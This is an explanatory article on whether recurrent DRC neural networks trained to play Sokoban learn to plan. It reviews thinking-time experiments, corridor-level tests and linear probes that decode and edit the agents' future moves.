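# Planning in recurrent Sokoban agents: what extra thinking time and edits to internal plans show

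## Sokoban, the agents studied and what "planning" means here

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked target squares. It is a common test of planning in artificial intelligence because one wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before this becomes obvious. Much of the recent work on it concerns one family of neural networks, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which learns the game from reward alone, with no built-in search procedure and no model of the rules. Researchers want to know whether such a network still learns to plan.

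Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind introduced the DRC network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They argued from its behaviour that it plans, partly because it solves more levels when given extra computation before its first move. Two other groups later trained their own DRC agents. One was Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation FAR.AI, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. The other was Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), mostly at the University of Cambridge, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Both groups decoded the agent's future moves from its internal activations, then changed those moves by editing the activations. But they trained different agents and use "planning" in slightly different senses.

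### The puzzle and its levels

On each step the agent moves one square up, down, left or right. If there is a box on the square it moves into, the agent pushes the box one square in the same direction, but it cannot pull boxes. If a wall or another box blocks the box being pushed, neither the agent nor the box moves.

Sokoban is hard because the agent can push boxes but not pull them. It can undo a walk by walking back, but to undo a push it has to reach the far side of the box, which is impossible when the box is in a corner. A box against an unbroken wall can slide along the wall but never leave it, so the level becomes unsolvable if there is no target along that wall. Even a push that looks good can make the level unsolvable, for example by moving a box onto a target where it blocks a passage the agent still needs.

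In 1997 Joseph Culberson proved that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that on boards of unlimited size it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The boards in these studies are small enough for an ordinary search program to solve exactly. Four boxes and an agent can stand on an empty 8×8 floor in about 38 million ways, and walls reduce that number. Taufeeque and colleagues ran the A* search algorithm on the levels, which took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level on a single processor. The DRC network they studied picks each move by applying a small convolutional layer nine times.

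All three groups took their levels from Boxoban, a collection that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) published under the title *boxoban levels*. Each level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring is always wall, which leaves an 8×8 playing area. The collection has three grades of difficulty:

- The unfiltered set has 900,000 training levels, 100,000 validation levels and 1,000 test levels, straight from a random level generator.
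- The medium set has 450,000 training and 50,000 validation levels.
- The hard set has 3,332 levels and no split.

The grades measure difficulty only indirectly, by which levels earlier networks failed. For the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a small DRC network whose memory they wiped at every step. It solved around 95% of unfiltered levels, and they kept freshly generated levels that it failed ten times in a row. For the hard set, they trained a larger DRC, without wiping its memory, on unfiltered and medium levels together, and kept medium-type levels that it also failed ten times. Because the network used to filter the medium set couldn't carry any computation over from one step to the next, an agent that can has an obvious way to do better on those levels. Guez and colleagues looked for a benefit from extra computation on this set.

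### How the network turns a board into a move

At every step, the network receives a picture of the board, and an encoder turns it into a grid with 32 numbers, or channels, for each square. The encoder consists of convolutional layers, which compute each square's output from that square and its near neighbours, using the same small filters at every square.

This encoded board, $e_t$, goes to a stack of $D$ ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent layer: it keeps a state from one moment to the next, and learned gates set how much of the old state survives and how much new material enters. In an ordinary LSTM the state is a flat list of numbers. In a ConvLSTM it is a grid with the same height and width as the board, and convolutions do the updating. Each layer keeps two such grids, a cell state $c$ (its longer memory) and a hidden state $h$ (its output). At every tick,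 or pass through the stack, it updates both from four inputs: the encoded board, the output of the layer below, and its own cell and hidden states from the tick before. With the letters that Taufeeque and colleagues use for the gates, and without the indices for layer and tick, the update is

$$c_{\text{new}} = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot j, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}}),$$

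where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The layer computes each of $f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$ by convolving the encoded board, the output of the layer below and its own previous hidden state with learned filters. The gate $f$ controls how much of the old cell state stays, $i$ and $j$ together form the new material, and $o$ scales what the layer passes on.

With three layers, every square of the board has 192 numbers, 32 hidden and 32 cell values per layer. This layout makes the network easier to inspect, because a researcher who wants to learn what it holds about a square can start at the matching position in the state. The match is not always exact. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that channels in one trained network are offset by a square or two from the part of the board they describe, and they had to correct for the shift.

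A 3×3 filter reaches only the neighbouring squares, so a signal in the recurrent layers moves at most one square per layer. The last layer's output feeds back into the first layer at the next tick, so earlier layers can use later results. A mechanism called pool-and-inject also takes the mean and maximum of each channel over the whole board, passes them through a learned linear map and supplies the result as an extra input at the next tick. This can transmit the information that a channel is active somewhere across the whole board at once, though details of where still travel square by square.

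One pass through all $D$ layers is a tick, and the network makes $N$ ticks before each move. The name DRC(D,N) records both numbers. For DRC(3,3), with $s_t$ for the whole recurrent state after step $t$ and $f_\theta$ for one tick,

$$s_t = f_\theta(f_\theta(f_\theta(s_{t-1}, e_t), e_t), e_t),$$

which makes nine layer applications in sequence per move. The state then carries over into the next step. This is why giving the agent the same board twice amounts to more computing time: the second round of ticks continues from where the first one stopped.

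After the last tick, the network flattens the output of the top layer and passes it through a small fully connected network that outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each available action. The value is a single number that estimates the total future reward.

Guez and colleagues tested what some of these parts contribute by removing them. Without pool-and-inject, the agent learned more slowly but ended up equally good. Without the feedback connection, its results varied more between runs and were slightly worse at the end. The board-shaped state mattered far more. A network of flat LSTMs, also with three layers and three ticks, solved 74% of unfiltered levels after a billion training steps, while DRC(3,3) solved 99%. Repeated ticks were less essential, since DRC(9,1), which has nine different layers and a single tick, learned slowly at first but reached about the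 same level as DRC(3,3).

### Why planning without a model would be surprising

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. A model-based agent has a component that predicts what each action will do to the world, and it plans by trying out actions in that model before it acts. DeepMind's MuZero is a standard example: it runs a tree search over a model that it has learned. A model-free agent has no such component. All three groups trained their DRC agents with IMPALA, a model-free method in which the basic update to the policy has the form

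$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t),$$

where $g_t$ is the reward that followed from step $t$ onwards, $v_t$ is the network's own estimate of it, and $\pi_\theta(a_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action taken. Actions that turned out better than the estimate become more likely. Nothing in the rule asks for a prediction of the next board, and nothing asks the network to consider a move that it does not make.

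Many textbook definitions of planning require deliberate use of a model, which would rule out planning in a model-free agent. Engineers had also assumed that such an agent would need help from its architecture, and had built networks structured to imitate a tree search or a forward simulation. Guez and colleagues tested several of these on unfiltered Sokoban. After a billion steps, I2A (which simulates futures with a learned model) solved 84% of levels, ATreeC (tree-shaped) 57% and Value Iteration Networks 56%, all well behind DRC(3,3). This is stronger evidence about architectures than about planning, because a plain convolutional network with no recurrence solved 92% in the same comparison and a deeper one, a ResNet, solved 96%. Either those networks plan too, or an agent can solve most unfiltered Sokoban levels without planning.

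Guez and colleagues defined planning using what they called a behaviourist approach. They argued that if a network were trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly, it would be odd to deny that it plans just because its internal workings look wrong. So they measured planning by its effects. An agent that plans should generalise across a huge space of situations, learn from relatively little data, and make good use of extra thinking time. The DRC did well on all three, but mechanisms other than planning might produce the same effects. The later groups set out to close this gap in the evidence.

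### Three trained agents

The agents share an architecture, a training method and a reward scheme, but differ in other respects. They earn +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off and +10 for finishing the level.

| | Guez and colleagues (2019) | Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) | Bush and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 80×80 colour image, 8×8 pixels per square | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square | 8×8 grid with seven on/off values per square, outer wall left out |
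| Actions | four moves and a no-op | four moves only | four moves and standing still |
| Reward per step | −0.01 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Training | 1 billion steps for the result below | 2.003 billion steps | 250 million steps |
| Levels solved by DRC(3,3) | 99% of unfiltered test | 99.3% of unfiltered test, 76.6% of medium validation | 97.3% of unfiltered test |

The gap between 99.3% and 97.3% is only 20 levels on a test set of 1,000, so the two later agents perform similarly on ordinary puzzles despite an eightfold difference in training. The 2019 paper also reports much higher scores on difficult levels, 95% on medium and 80% on hard. Those are the best results across all its agents, including some trained directly on medium levels, so they aren't a fair comparison for an agent trained only on unfiltered levels.

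Bush's agent can choose to wait, using an action called NOOP ("no operation") that leaves it where it is. Taufeeque's agent has no such action, and Taufeeque and colleagues interpret its habit of walking in circles as a substitute. Experimenters can still give either agent thinking steps, in which it receives the same position again and computes, but its move does not count. Guez and Bush do this by replacing the chosen action with one that does nothing, while Taufeeque does not carry out the chosen move.

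The explicit penalty per step is ten times as large for Taufeeque's agent, but the overall difference in the incentive to hurry is smaller because all three groups also discount future reward by a factor of 0.97 per step. In a level that takes 30 moves, the median solution length in the unfiltered training set, one wasted step at the start reduces the discounted value of the final +10 by about 0.12, which is more than the explicit penalty in either setting. Both agents therefore have a real incentive to hurry, and any time they spend not pushing boxes needs an explanation.

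### Plans, planning and search

Taufeeque and colleagues pointed out that the 2019 paper claimed the DRC plans without saying precisely what that means. They offered three definitions. The first is that a *plan* is a sequence of future actions. Any agent that is going to act has a plan in this weak sense, since there is some fact about what it will do, so the second definition matters more.

Let $z_t$ be the network's internal state at time $t$, let $s_k$ be a possible later state of the game, and let $a_k$ be the action that the agent takes there. Let $m$ be a simple model such as logistic regression. The network *causally represents* its plan if it meets two conditions:

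1. **Prediction.** For later steps $k > t$, $a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$. In words, what the model reads from the present state matches what the agent goes on to do, not every time but with "sufficient accuracy" on average.
2. **Causality.** If someone modifies $z_t$, the agent's later actions change to match what $m$ now reads from it, so that the same relation still holds.

In Sokoban, $s_k$ mainly supplies a location. Suppose that at the first step $m$ decodes from the network's state that the next box to leave a certain square will go left. If the agent pushes a box left off that square twenty steps later, the prediction was correct. If a researcher edits the first-step state so that $m$ outputs "up" for the same square, and the agent later pushes the box up, the causality condition also holds in this case.

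The model $m$ must be simple because a powerful enough one could recover the board from $z_t$ and solve the level itself, and its success would then be no evidence of what the network had worked out. "Sufficient accuracy" has no fixed threshold, so in practice a network can meet the definition to a greater or lesser degree. The second condition excludes cases where the information is present but the network doesn't use it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes much the same distinction for language models, separating representations that are merely compatible with planning from sites that causally drive the output.

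*Search*, the third definition, is a process that generates several full or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. The plans need not spell out exact future boards. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues break search down into a representation of states, a transition model (which state follows from which action), a heuristic for choosing what to examine next and a value function for choosing the best plan.

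Bush and colleagues define planning itself, and their definition falls somewhere between the last two. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This stays close to existing usage in classical AI, neuroscience and reinforcement learning, except that the agent can predict consequences by any method and doesn't need an explicit world model. The first and third conditions together come close to a causally represented plan, and the second adds the requirement that the agent evaluate its plans.

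An agent could meet some of these definitions and fail others. Suppose an agent always stores arrows along the shortest route from a box to the nearest target, then pushes the box along them. A simple model could read the agent's future pushes from the arrows, and turning an arrow would make the agent push the box in the new direction, so the agent causally represents its plan. But it doesn't predict what the pushes will lead to, so it fails Bush's evaluation condition, and it does not search. For example, if the nearest target is in the mouth of a corridor and another box is at the far end, the agent will still push the first box into the mouth and block its own way in.

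A second rule could erase any route that would close a corridor the agent still needs and draw a different one. The agent would then reject plans because of their consequences, and would seem to meet all three of Bush's conditions. It is less clear whether it would be searching, because it would produce one plan after another without ever holding two side by side and comparing their values. The real DRC agent may well be a similar borderline case. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that it does not search in their sense, which is compatible with Bush and colleagues' conclusion that a similar agent plans in theirs.

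A network can hold a readable plan without benefiting from extra thinking time. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet, a feedforward network with no memory between steps, on the same levels as the DRC. A linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a label off a network's activations) recovered the ResNet's future box pushes about as well as the DRC's. But the ResNet computes everything afresh at each step, so showing it the same board again changes nothing, and it cannot meet the 2019 thinking-time criterion for planning. The team reports decoding results for this network but no editing results, so we know only that it meets the prediction half of their definition.

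### The rival hypothesis: learned heuristics

Bush and colleagues raise the main alternative to planning, which is that the DRC's planning-like behaviour is only the result of complex learned heuristics. A heuristic here is a rule for choosing moves from features of the current board without working out what those moves will lead to, such as "never push a box into a corner without a target". A network with over a million parameters and up to two billion steps of practice could learn a great many such rules, including some too intricate to put into words.

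Such an account can explain a lot. Good rules are enough for high scores. Extra time can also help without the agent looking further ahead. When a level begins, the recurrent state holds nothing about that level, and most information about distant walls and boxes has to spread square by square. A rule that depends on a far corner of the board may lack its inputs for the first few ticks, so a short wait would improve the move. Successful decoding doesn't require planning either, because regular behaviour is predictable. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) makes this point about language models with the example of a system that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, even though the task requires no planning.

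Editing the activations tests this hypothesis more strongly, though perhaps less than one would hope. If the decoded moves were only a by-product of rules that run elsewhere, changing them should not steer the agent toward the new moves. Successful steering is therefore strong evidence against the by-product version. It is not evidence against the arrow-drawing agent above, which edits would steer perfectly even though it follows rules blindly. Ruling out that agent requires evidence that the network revises its stored moves because of where they lead.

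## What extra thinking time does to performance

The earliest evidence that DRC agents plan comes from their behavior, not from the network's internals. If an agent solves more levels after a pause in which it learns nothing new about the level, the extra computation must be useful. Whether that computation is planning depends on which additional levels the agent solves, how long a pause they require, and whether a simpler process could produce the same gains.

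### The procedure and the size of the gain

The experimenter gives the agent $n$ thinking steps on the first position of a level, discarding the move it chooses on each, and then lets it play. Write $g_\theta$ for all the ticks of one step, $e_1$ for the encoded first board and $s_0$ for the recurrent state at the start of the level. Then

$$s_k = g_\theta(s_{k-1}, e_1), \qquad k = 1, \dots, n+1,$$

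and only the move chosen from $s_{n+1}$ reaches the game. A DRC(3,3) agent without thinking steps has run three ticks before its first move, and one with six thinking steps has run 21. The weights stay exactly as training left them.

Guez and colleagues ran this test first. They made five DRC networks take up to ten thinking steps on the same 5,000 medium levels, and success rose by about 5%. A network built from an ordinary flat LSTM did not improve.

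In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) repeated the test with FAR.AI's DRC(3,3) agent on all 50,000 medium validation levels, using nine settings between 0 and 16 thinking steps. Their paper is the first version of the FAR.AI paper that later appeared with Taufeeque as first author. The agent solved 76.6% of levels with no thinking steps and a peak of 81.3% with six. With more steps, success levelled off or fell slightly, according to *Pacing Outside the Box*, a summary for general readers by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024).

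The later agent, from FAR.AI, gained 4.7 percentage points on the medium validation set with six thinking steps. In the older experiment, Guez and colleagues forced at most ten steps, and Garriga-Alonso and colleagues put the gain at 4.5%. The second billion steps of training raised the FAR.AI agent's success on medium levels by 6.2 points, so the gain from six thinking steps was about three quarters as large.

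Bush and colleagues also found the effect in their agent when they gave it up to five thinking steps on samples of 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels. They trained two networks of other shapes, DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9), for 100 million steps. With five thinking steps, DRC(9,1) solved an additional 5.3% of medium levels and DRC(1,9) an additional 0.8%. So three groups have seen the effect in separately trained agents, but its size varies widely with the network.

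### Which levels change

The net gain hides movement in both directions. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared each medium level with and without six thinking steps:

| Outcome with six thinking steps | Share of all levels |
|---|---|
| Solved, but unsolved without thinking | 6.87% |
| Unsolved, but solved without thinking | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher return | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same return | 50.16% |
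| Solved both times, with a lower return | 5.26% |
| Unsolved both times | 16.50% |

The return is the total reward, so a higher return on a solved level mostly means fewer moves. With extra thinking time, the agent solves 29% of the levels it would otherwise fail, but fails 3% of those it would otherwise solve.

Any disturbance to the starting state would probably flip some levels each way, so the 6.87% is weak evidence on its own. The stronger evidence is that the agent gains three levels for each one it loses. Among the levels it solves both times, it also improves its solution on more than three for each one where its solution gets worse. With 50,000 levels, this imbalance can't be due to sampling luck, but it was measured on only one trained network.

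Garriga-Alonso and colleagues grouped levels by the number of thinking steps at which the agent first solved them. The average length of the shortest solution, computed with A*, tended to rise with the number of thinking steps. Selection explains some of this, since the levels the agent solves without thinking are bound to be easier, but it doesn't explain why the length keeps rising among the levels that do need thinking.

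Another measure of a level's difficulty is the number of positions that A* has to examine to solve it, which reflects how much trial and error the level demands from that program. A* examines positions in order of the moves made so far plus an estimate of the moves still to come. The estimate here was the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls. The number of positions examined had only a weak positive correlation with the thinking steps that the DRC needed, and the results were noisy for small numbers of steps. Solution length fits the DRC's need for time much better. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suspect that the DRC relies on different heuristics from the one they gave A*. That seems reasonable, so the weak correlation can't rule out search, though it does count against a close match with this particular search.

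Thinking time also changes how the agent plays. In one level, the agent without thinking time starts by pushing a nearby box one square to the right. It then goes back for a second box, but by then it can no longer get a third box to its target, so it can't solve the level. After six thinking steps, it pushes the second box to its target first and solves the level.

To test whether this pattern is general, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues recorded when the first, second, third and fourth boxes reached targets. Across all levels, thinking time made every box arrive sooner. In the levels that the agent solved only with thinking time, thinking delayed the first three boxes but made the fourth arrive sooner. The fourth-box result is weak evidence, because an agent that fails a level never has all four boxes on targets at once. It can record a fourth arrival only in an unusual episode, such as one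 in which it pushes an earlier box off its target. The first-box delay is the most reliable part of the result, since even a failing agent usually gets one box onto a target. Without thinking time, the agent takes immediate rewards too early in these levels.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that such impatience could be a good policy on average, and a rough calculation supports this. If the agent waited six steps on every level, it would collect each finishing bonus six steps later. At a discount of 0.97 per step, the bonus would be worth $0.97^6 \approx 0.83$ of its former value, while the success rate on medium levels would rise only by a factor of $81.3/76.6 \approx 1.06$. Leaving aside the moves that thinking saves on some levels, the agent would lose about 12% of its discounted finishing bonus. It would lose even more on the unfiltered levels it trains on, because it already solves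 nearly all of them. So the gain from forced thinking doesn't mean that training missed an easy way to increase reward. To benefit from waiting, the agent would have to tell which levels require it.

### How the effect grows during training

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also measured the effect of extra thinking time at points throughout training, by subtracting the success rate with no thinking steps from the rate with eight. The effect was already strong on medium levels after 70 million training steps, about 3.5% of the total. It then kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones.

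They propose two reasons for the decline. The agent gets better at medium levels and needs less thought for them, and it learns to take extra time on its own when a level requires it (the subject of the next section). Part of the decline may also be because extra thinking had far fewer failed levels left to fix. The agent failed 52.1% of medium levels after 100 million training steps but only 23.4% at the end. On the hard set it still fails 57.2% of levels at the end of training, so the effect has plenty of room to grow.

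The agent learns to use extra thinking time while it is still learning the game, even though every step of delay reduces its reward. After 100 million training steps, it already benefited from a pause but solved fewer than half of the medium levels.

### When thinking hurts, or is not enough

Extra thinking time makes the agent perform worse on some levels. In one of them, the agent without thinking time pushes the boxes onto their targets in a sensible order. After six thinking steps, it starts with a different box, then has to walk back for the one it should have pushed first. It still solves the level, but more slowly.

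A search program that keeps its best solution so far never does worse with more time, because it replaces that solution only when it finds a better one. The DRC has no such guarantee and can switch from a good choice to a worse one during the pause.

Longer pauses show this more clearly. In the revised version of their paper, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested the agent with pauses that doubled from 2 to 128 steps on 23 collections of levels made for human players. Many of these levels were larger than the 10×10 boards it had trained on. The agent improved on eleven collections with at least one pause length, and on six of these it did best with only two or four steps. For example, its success rate on a set designed for children rose from 86.9% to 93.4% with two thinking steps. Each of these results is the best of seven pause lengths on a small collection, so they overstate the gain somewhat.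 The agent solved none of the 192 levels in six other collections at any pause length.

A few single levels behave very differently:

- One level is solved with any pause from 0 to 16 steps and lost with 32 or more.
- Another is solved only with 32 steps or more.
- A third, from a collection called XSokoban, needs 128 steps. That is 387 ticks before the first move, and a longer wait than the longest episode in training, which lasted 120 steps.
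- On two more levels the agent fails however long it thinks, although it finds decent partial solutions.

I would not put much weight on the 128-step level as evidence that extra thinking time helps. A slowly drifting recurrent state would also turn an occasional failure into a success, or the reverse.

The same team also built a family of zig-zag levels, in which the agent has to push boxes from the left side of the board to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. The agent solves these levels up to a 15×15 board with five lanes. On every larger board it fails, pushing boxes through some of the lanes but never finding the whole route. The route-building process therefore stops working beyond a certain length. If the network could repeat one route-building operation for as long as necessary, a few more lanes should only take more time.

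### From better play to planning

Guez and colleagues treated the use of extra thinking time as one of the essential properties of a planning algorithm. Spelled out, the argument from the effect to planning has five steps:

1. During thinking steps, the network receives no information that the first picture did not already contain.
2. The agent nevertheless solves more levels afterwards.
3. So the extra computation improves its choice of moves.
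4. In Sokoban, computation can improve the choice of early moves only by working out where they lead.
5. So the extra computation is planning.

The first three steps are solid, since the picture does not change during the pause and the gains clearly outnumber the losses. Almost all the doubt is about step 4. Planners generally do better with more time, but agents that don't plan might too, so the improvement alone doesn't establish planning.

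A comparison with the ResNet, which cannot use thinking steps, suggests that difficult levels don't require computation that carries over from one step to the next, even if the DRC benefits from it. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues plotted success on harder levels against success on unfiltered levels for many stages of training, and the two networks follow nearly the same curve. When each solves 95.4% of unfiltered levels, the DRC solves 47.9% of medium levels and the ResNet 50.0%. The gap is wider at 97.9%, where the DRC solves 66.6% and the ResNet 59.4%.

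The main objection to step 4 is that the learned-heuristics account could also explain the improvement. A fixed set of rules could play better after a pause because information about distant walls and boxes has had time to cross the board. Alternatively, the recurrent state may need time to settle, since it starts every level at the same values and the output layers may work best with the values typical of the middle of a level.

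The flat LSTM's failure to improve doesn't rule out the objection. A flat LSTM has no board-shaped state for information to cross, so it would gain nothing from waiting even if the objection were correct.

The architecture provides a better test of whether extra thinking helps only by giving signals time to cross the board. In DRC(3,3), a signal can travel up to nine squares per step, including diagonally, and any two squares of the 8×8 playing area are at most seven such moves apart. Raw information can therefore cross the whole board before the agent's first move, even without thinking steps. If crossing the board were the only obstacle, it is hard to see why success would keep rising up to six thinking steps. The results for DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) also suggest that distance isn't the only obstacle. Both apply nine layers per step, so signals travel equally far, but DRC(9,1) gained 5.3%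 and DRC(1,9) gained 0.8%. This comparison is weaker evidence because DRC(1,9) is a poorer player overall and may be unable to use the information that reaches it.

The objection is stronger for the smallest network, DRC(1,1), which applies only one layer per step. Pool-and-inject gives it board-wide averages, but any other signal in its recurrent layer needs up to seven steps to cross the playing area. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that DRC(1,1) also benefits from thinking time, but unlike with DRC(3,3), longer pauses do not add levels with longer solutions. They take this as a sign that DRC(1,1) can plan only a short way ahead. The same result would also be expected if the pause mostly gave missing information time to arrive.

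Settling is harder to exclude, because the architecture sets no limit on how long it might take. In its simplest form, though, settling would take about the same time on every level. The link between thinking time and solution length is only weak evidence against this, because levels with long solutions differ from those with short ones in many other ways. A better test would vary how far ahead the agent has to look and keep everything else as similar as possible.

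### The corridor test

Bush and colleagues built levels that come close to this. Each has a corridor with a single entrance, and a box and its target at the far end. Another target is on the entrance square, with a second box right next to it, and the agent starts next to that box. The obvious first move, pushing the second box onto the entrance target for a reward, blocks the corridor, so the agent can never reach the box at the far end. To solve the level, the agent has to push the second box out of the way and go in.

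They made each level with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, then added rotated and reflected copies. The agent solved at least half of the levels with the following pauses:

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed | Ticks before the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 | 3 |
| 6 squares | 1 | 6 |
| 10 squares | 2 | 9 |
| 14 squares | 3 | 12 |

The published description contains two errors. The discussion of the results gives the second corridor length as 4, but the set has no corridors of that length, so this must mean 6. The description also reports 8 original levels and 80 levels of each length, but 8 levels in all eight orientations would make 64, and 80 would require 10 originals. Neither error affects the pattern, but there are few truly different levels either way, since rotated copies of one level are not independent tests.

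Every four extra squares of corridor required about one more thinking step. Bush and colleagues could only add whole steps, so the true rate could be anywhere from just under three to just under six squares per step, but longer corridors clearly required more steps.

The time the agent needs depends on the length of the route, which suggests that some process advances along the corridor. This is good evidence against a fixed settling time, which would be the same for short and long corridors. It also counts against slow arrival of raw information. A corridor of 14 squares has to bend to fit on an 8×8 board, so its ends are at most seven squares apart for a signal that passes straight through walls, as signals in a convolutional network do. Such a signal can cover that distance in one ordinary step.

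The test also helps explain why the gain on ordinary levels is only a few points. In a corridor level, the agent can make the level unsolvable with its first move, after only three ticks. In most levels, it has to walk to a box first and computes at every step, so it would have had much of the added thinking time anyway.

A more specific version of the objection survives. Suppose the network marks the square beside the far box as one the agent must reach, then marks the open square next to it, and so on until the marks reach the entrance. A learned rule against pushing boxes onto marked squares would then prevent the bad push. This process would need more time for longer corridors, as Bush and colleagues found, and one could describe it as nothing more than information spreading over the board. But the information that spreads describes a route the agent will have to take, not just where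 the walls and boxes are, and it changes the first push because the bad push would block that route. By Bush and colleagues' definition, this looks a lot like planning. It need not be search in the stricter sense, since the network never has to compare two complete plans.

Longer corridors also make the boards more unusual, with more walls and bends, and a recurrent state might take longer to settle on an unusual board. Bush and colleagues did not separate this effect from that of route length. A further test could keep the winding corridor but remove the box and target at its end, so that the tempting push becomes the right one. If the agent then made that push without delay, but still needed three thinking steps to avoid it when the far box was present, the unusual layout could not be the reason it needed those steps.

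Behaviour alone cannot show what travels down the corridor, but the network's activations give some evidence. When Bush and colleagues decoded the agent's planned path during the pause, they saw it grow backwards from the far end to the entrance, after which the first push changed. Taufeeque and colleagues later found convolution weights in the FAR.AI agent that extend planned moves in this way. This makes a spreading route a more likely explanation than a state that merely needs time to settle.

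## Decoding future moves from the network's activations

If the agent works out a route during a pause, its recurrent state should contain that route before the agent takes it. The two later groups looked for these routes by training simple classifiers to predict the agent's moves many steps ahead from its state at a single moment. The classifiers work well, but it is harder to tell whether more computation makes the routes they find better or only more definite.

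### Linear probes and their labels

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results to get a score for each possible answer, and outputs the answer with the highest score. Bush and colleagues applied the same probe to every square of the board. If $g_{x,y}$ stands for the 32 cell-state values that one layer holds at square $(x,y)$, the score for answer $k$ is

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g_{x,y}.$$

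The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never, so the probe has $5 \times 32 = 160$ weights. It receives the numbers for only one square and cannot follow a path to the next, so it is too simple to solve a level itself.

The correct answers, or labels, come from the agent's own behaviour. The researchers record a whole episode, then mark each square at each step with what happens there next. The box-direction label is the direction in which a box will next leave the square. For the agent-direction label, Bush and colleagues used the direction of the step that next brings the agent onto the square. Taufeeque and colleagues used the direction in which the agent next leaves the square, although they describe their labels as the same as Bush's.

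A small board shows the difference:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | agent | floor | floor | floor |
| **2** | floor | box | floor | target |

Suppose the agent steps down to a2 and then moves right twice, pushing the box from b2 to c2 and from c2 onto the target. Before its first move, the labels are:

| Square | Box direction | Agent direction, arrival (Bush) | Agent direction, departure (Taufeeque) |
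|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | never | never | down |
| a2 | never | down | right |
| b2 | right | right | right |
| c2 | right | right | never |
| d2 | never | never | never |

The other three squares have "never" in every column. The labels change as the agent moves. For example, once the agent is on a2, the arrival label for that square becomes "never", because the agent will not step onto it again.

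The box label and the arrival label match on b2 and c2, as they do wherever a push takes place, because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto it. Bush and colleagues also tried the reverse labels, the agent's departure and the box's arrival. With one-square probes, the scores for these labels were moderately lower for the agent and slightly lower for boxes.

Accuracy is a poor measure because most squares have the label "never". On the small board, a probe that always predicted "never" would be right about boxes on six of the eight squares. The detailed scores that Bush and colleagues report imply that, on real boards, it would be right about boxes on roughly 90% of squares and about the agent on roughly 80%.

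The F1 score avoids this problem by combining two quantities. For the answer "right", precision $P$ is the share of squares marked "right" that really have that label, and recall $R$ is the share of squares with that label that the probe finds. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A probe that predicts "never" for every square has zero recall for "right", so its $F_1$ for "right" is 0. A probe that marks b2, c2 and d2 as "right" finds both correct squares but also marks a wrong one, so $P = 2/3$, $R = 1$ and $F_1 = 0.8$. Bush and colleagues report macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five classes, so each rare direction counts as much as "never".

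### How accurately the probes predict moves

Bush and colleagues trained separate probes for the three layers of their DRC(3,3) agent, using the cell state after the last tick of each step. The training data came from 3,000 episodes, and the test data from another 1,000 on levels that the agent had not trained on. For comparison, they trained probes of the same kind on the raw board, where the input for each square is seven on/off values instead of 32 activations. They also gave both kinds of probe a wider view, a 3×3 patch around the square. Averaging their scores for the five answers gives these macro F1 values:

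| Input | Agent, one square | Agent, 3×3 patch | Box, one square | Box, 3×3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The wider patch doubles the scores for the raw board but adds much less for the network's state, only one or two points for boxes in layer 2. Patches of 5×5 and 7×7 squares gave the same pattern. So the network stores most of its information about a square's future at that square. Layer 1 is a partial exception, gaining about eight points from the wider patch. Channels offset by one square from the part of the board they describe, like those in the FAR.AI network, could produce such a gain.

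The raw-board comparison is easy to beat because whether a box will leave a square to the left or right depends on walls and targets elsewhere, and a linear probe that receives only that square's contents has almost no information about them. The comparison shows that the probe isn't working out the moves by itself. Bush and colleagues also probed the same network early in training, which is necessary to find out how much of the score depends on what the network has learned.

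They also tested whether the network represents the direction of a move or only its location. The scores were only slightly higher when the labels omitted direction and recorded just whether the agent or a box would use a square again. So when a probe correctly predicts that a box will leave a square, it usually predicts the direction correctly too.

Taufeeque and colleagues gave their probes more inputs, the 192 hidden and cell values at a square across all three layers. The task was also more difficult because the data came from the hard levels, which an agent can't solve by always taking the nearest reward. The probes reached an F1 of 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions.

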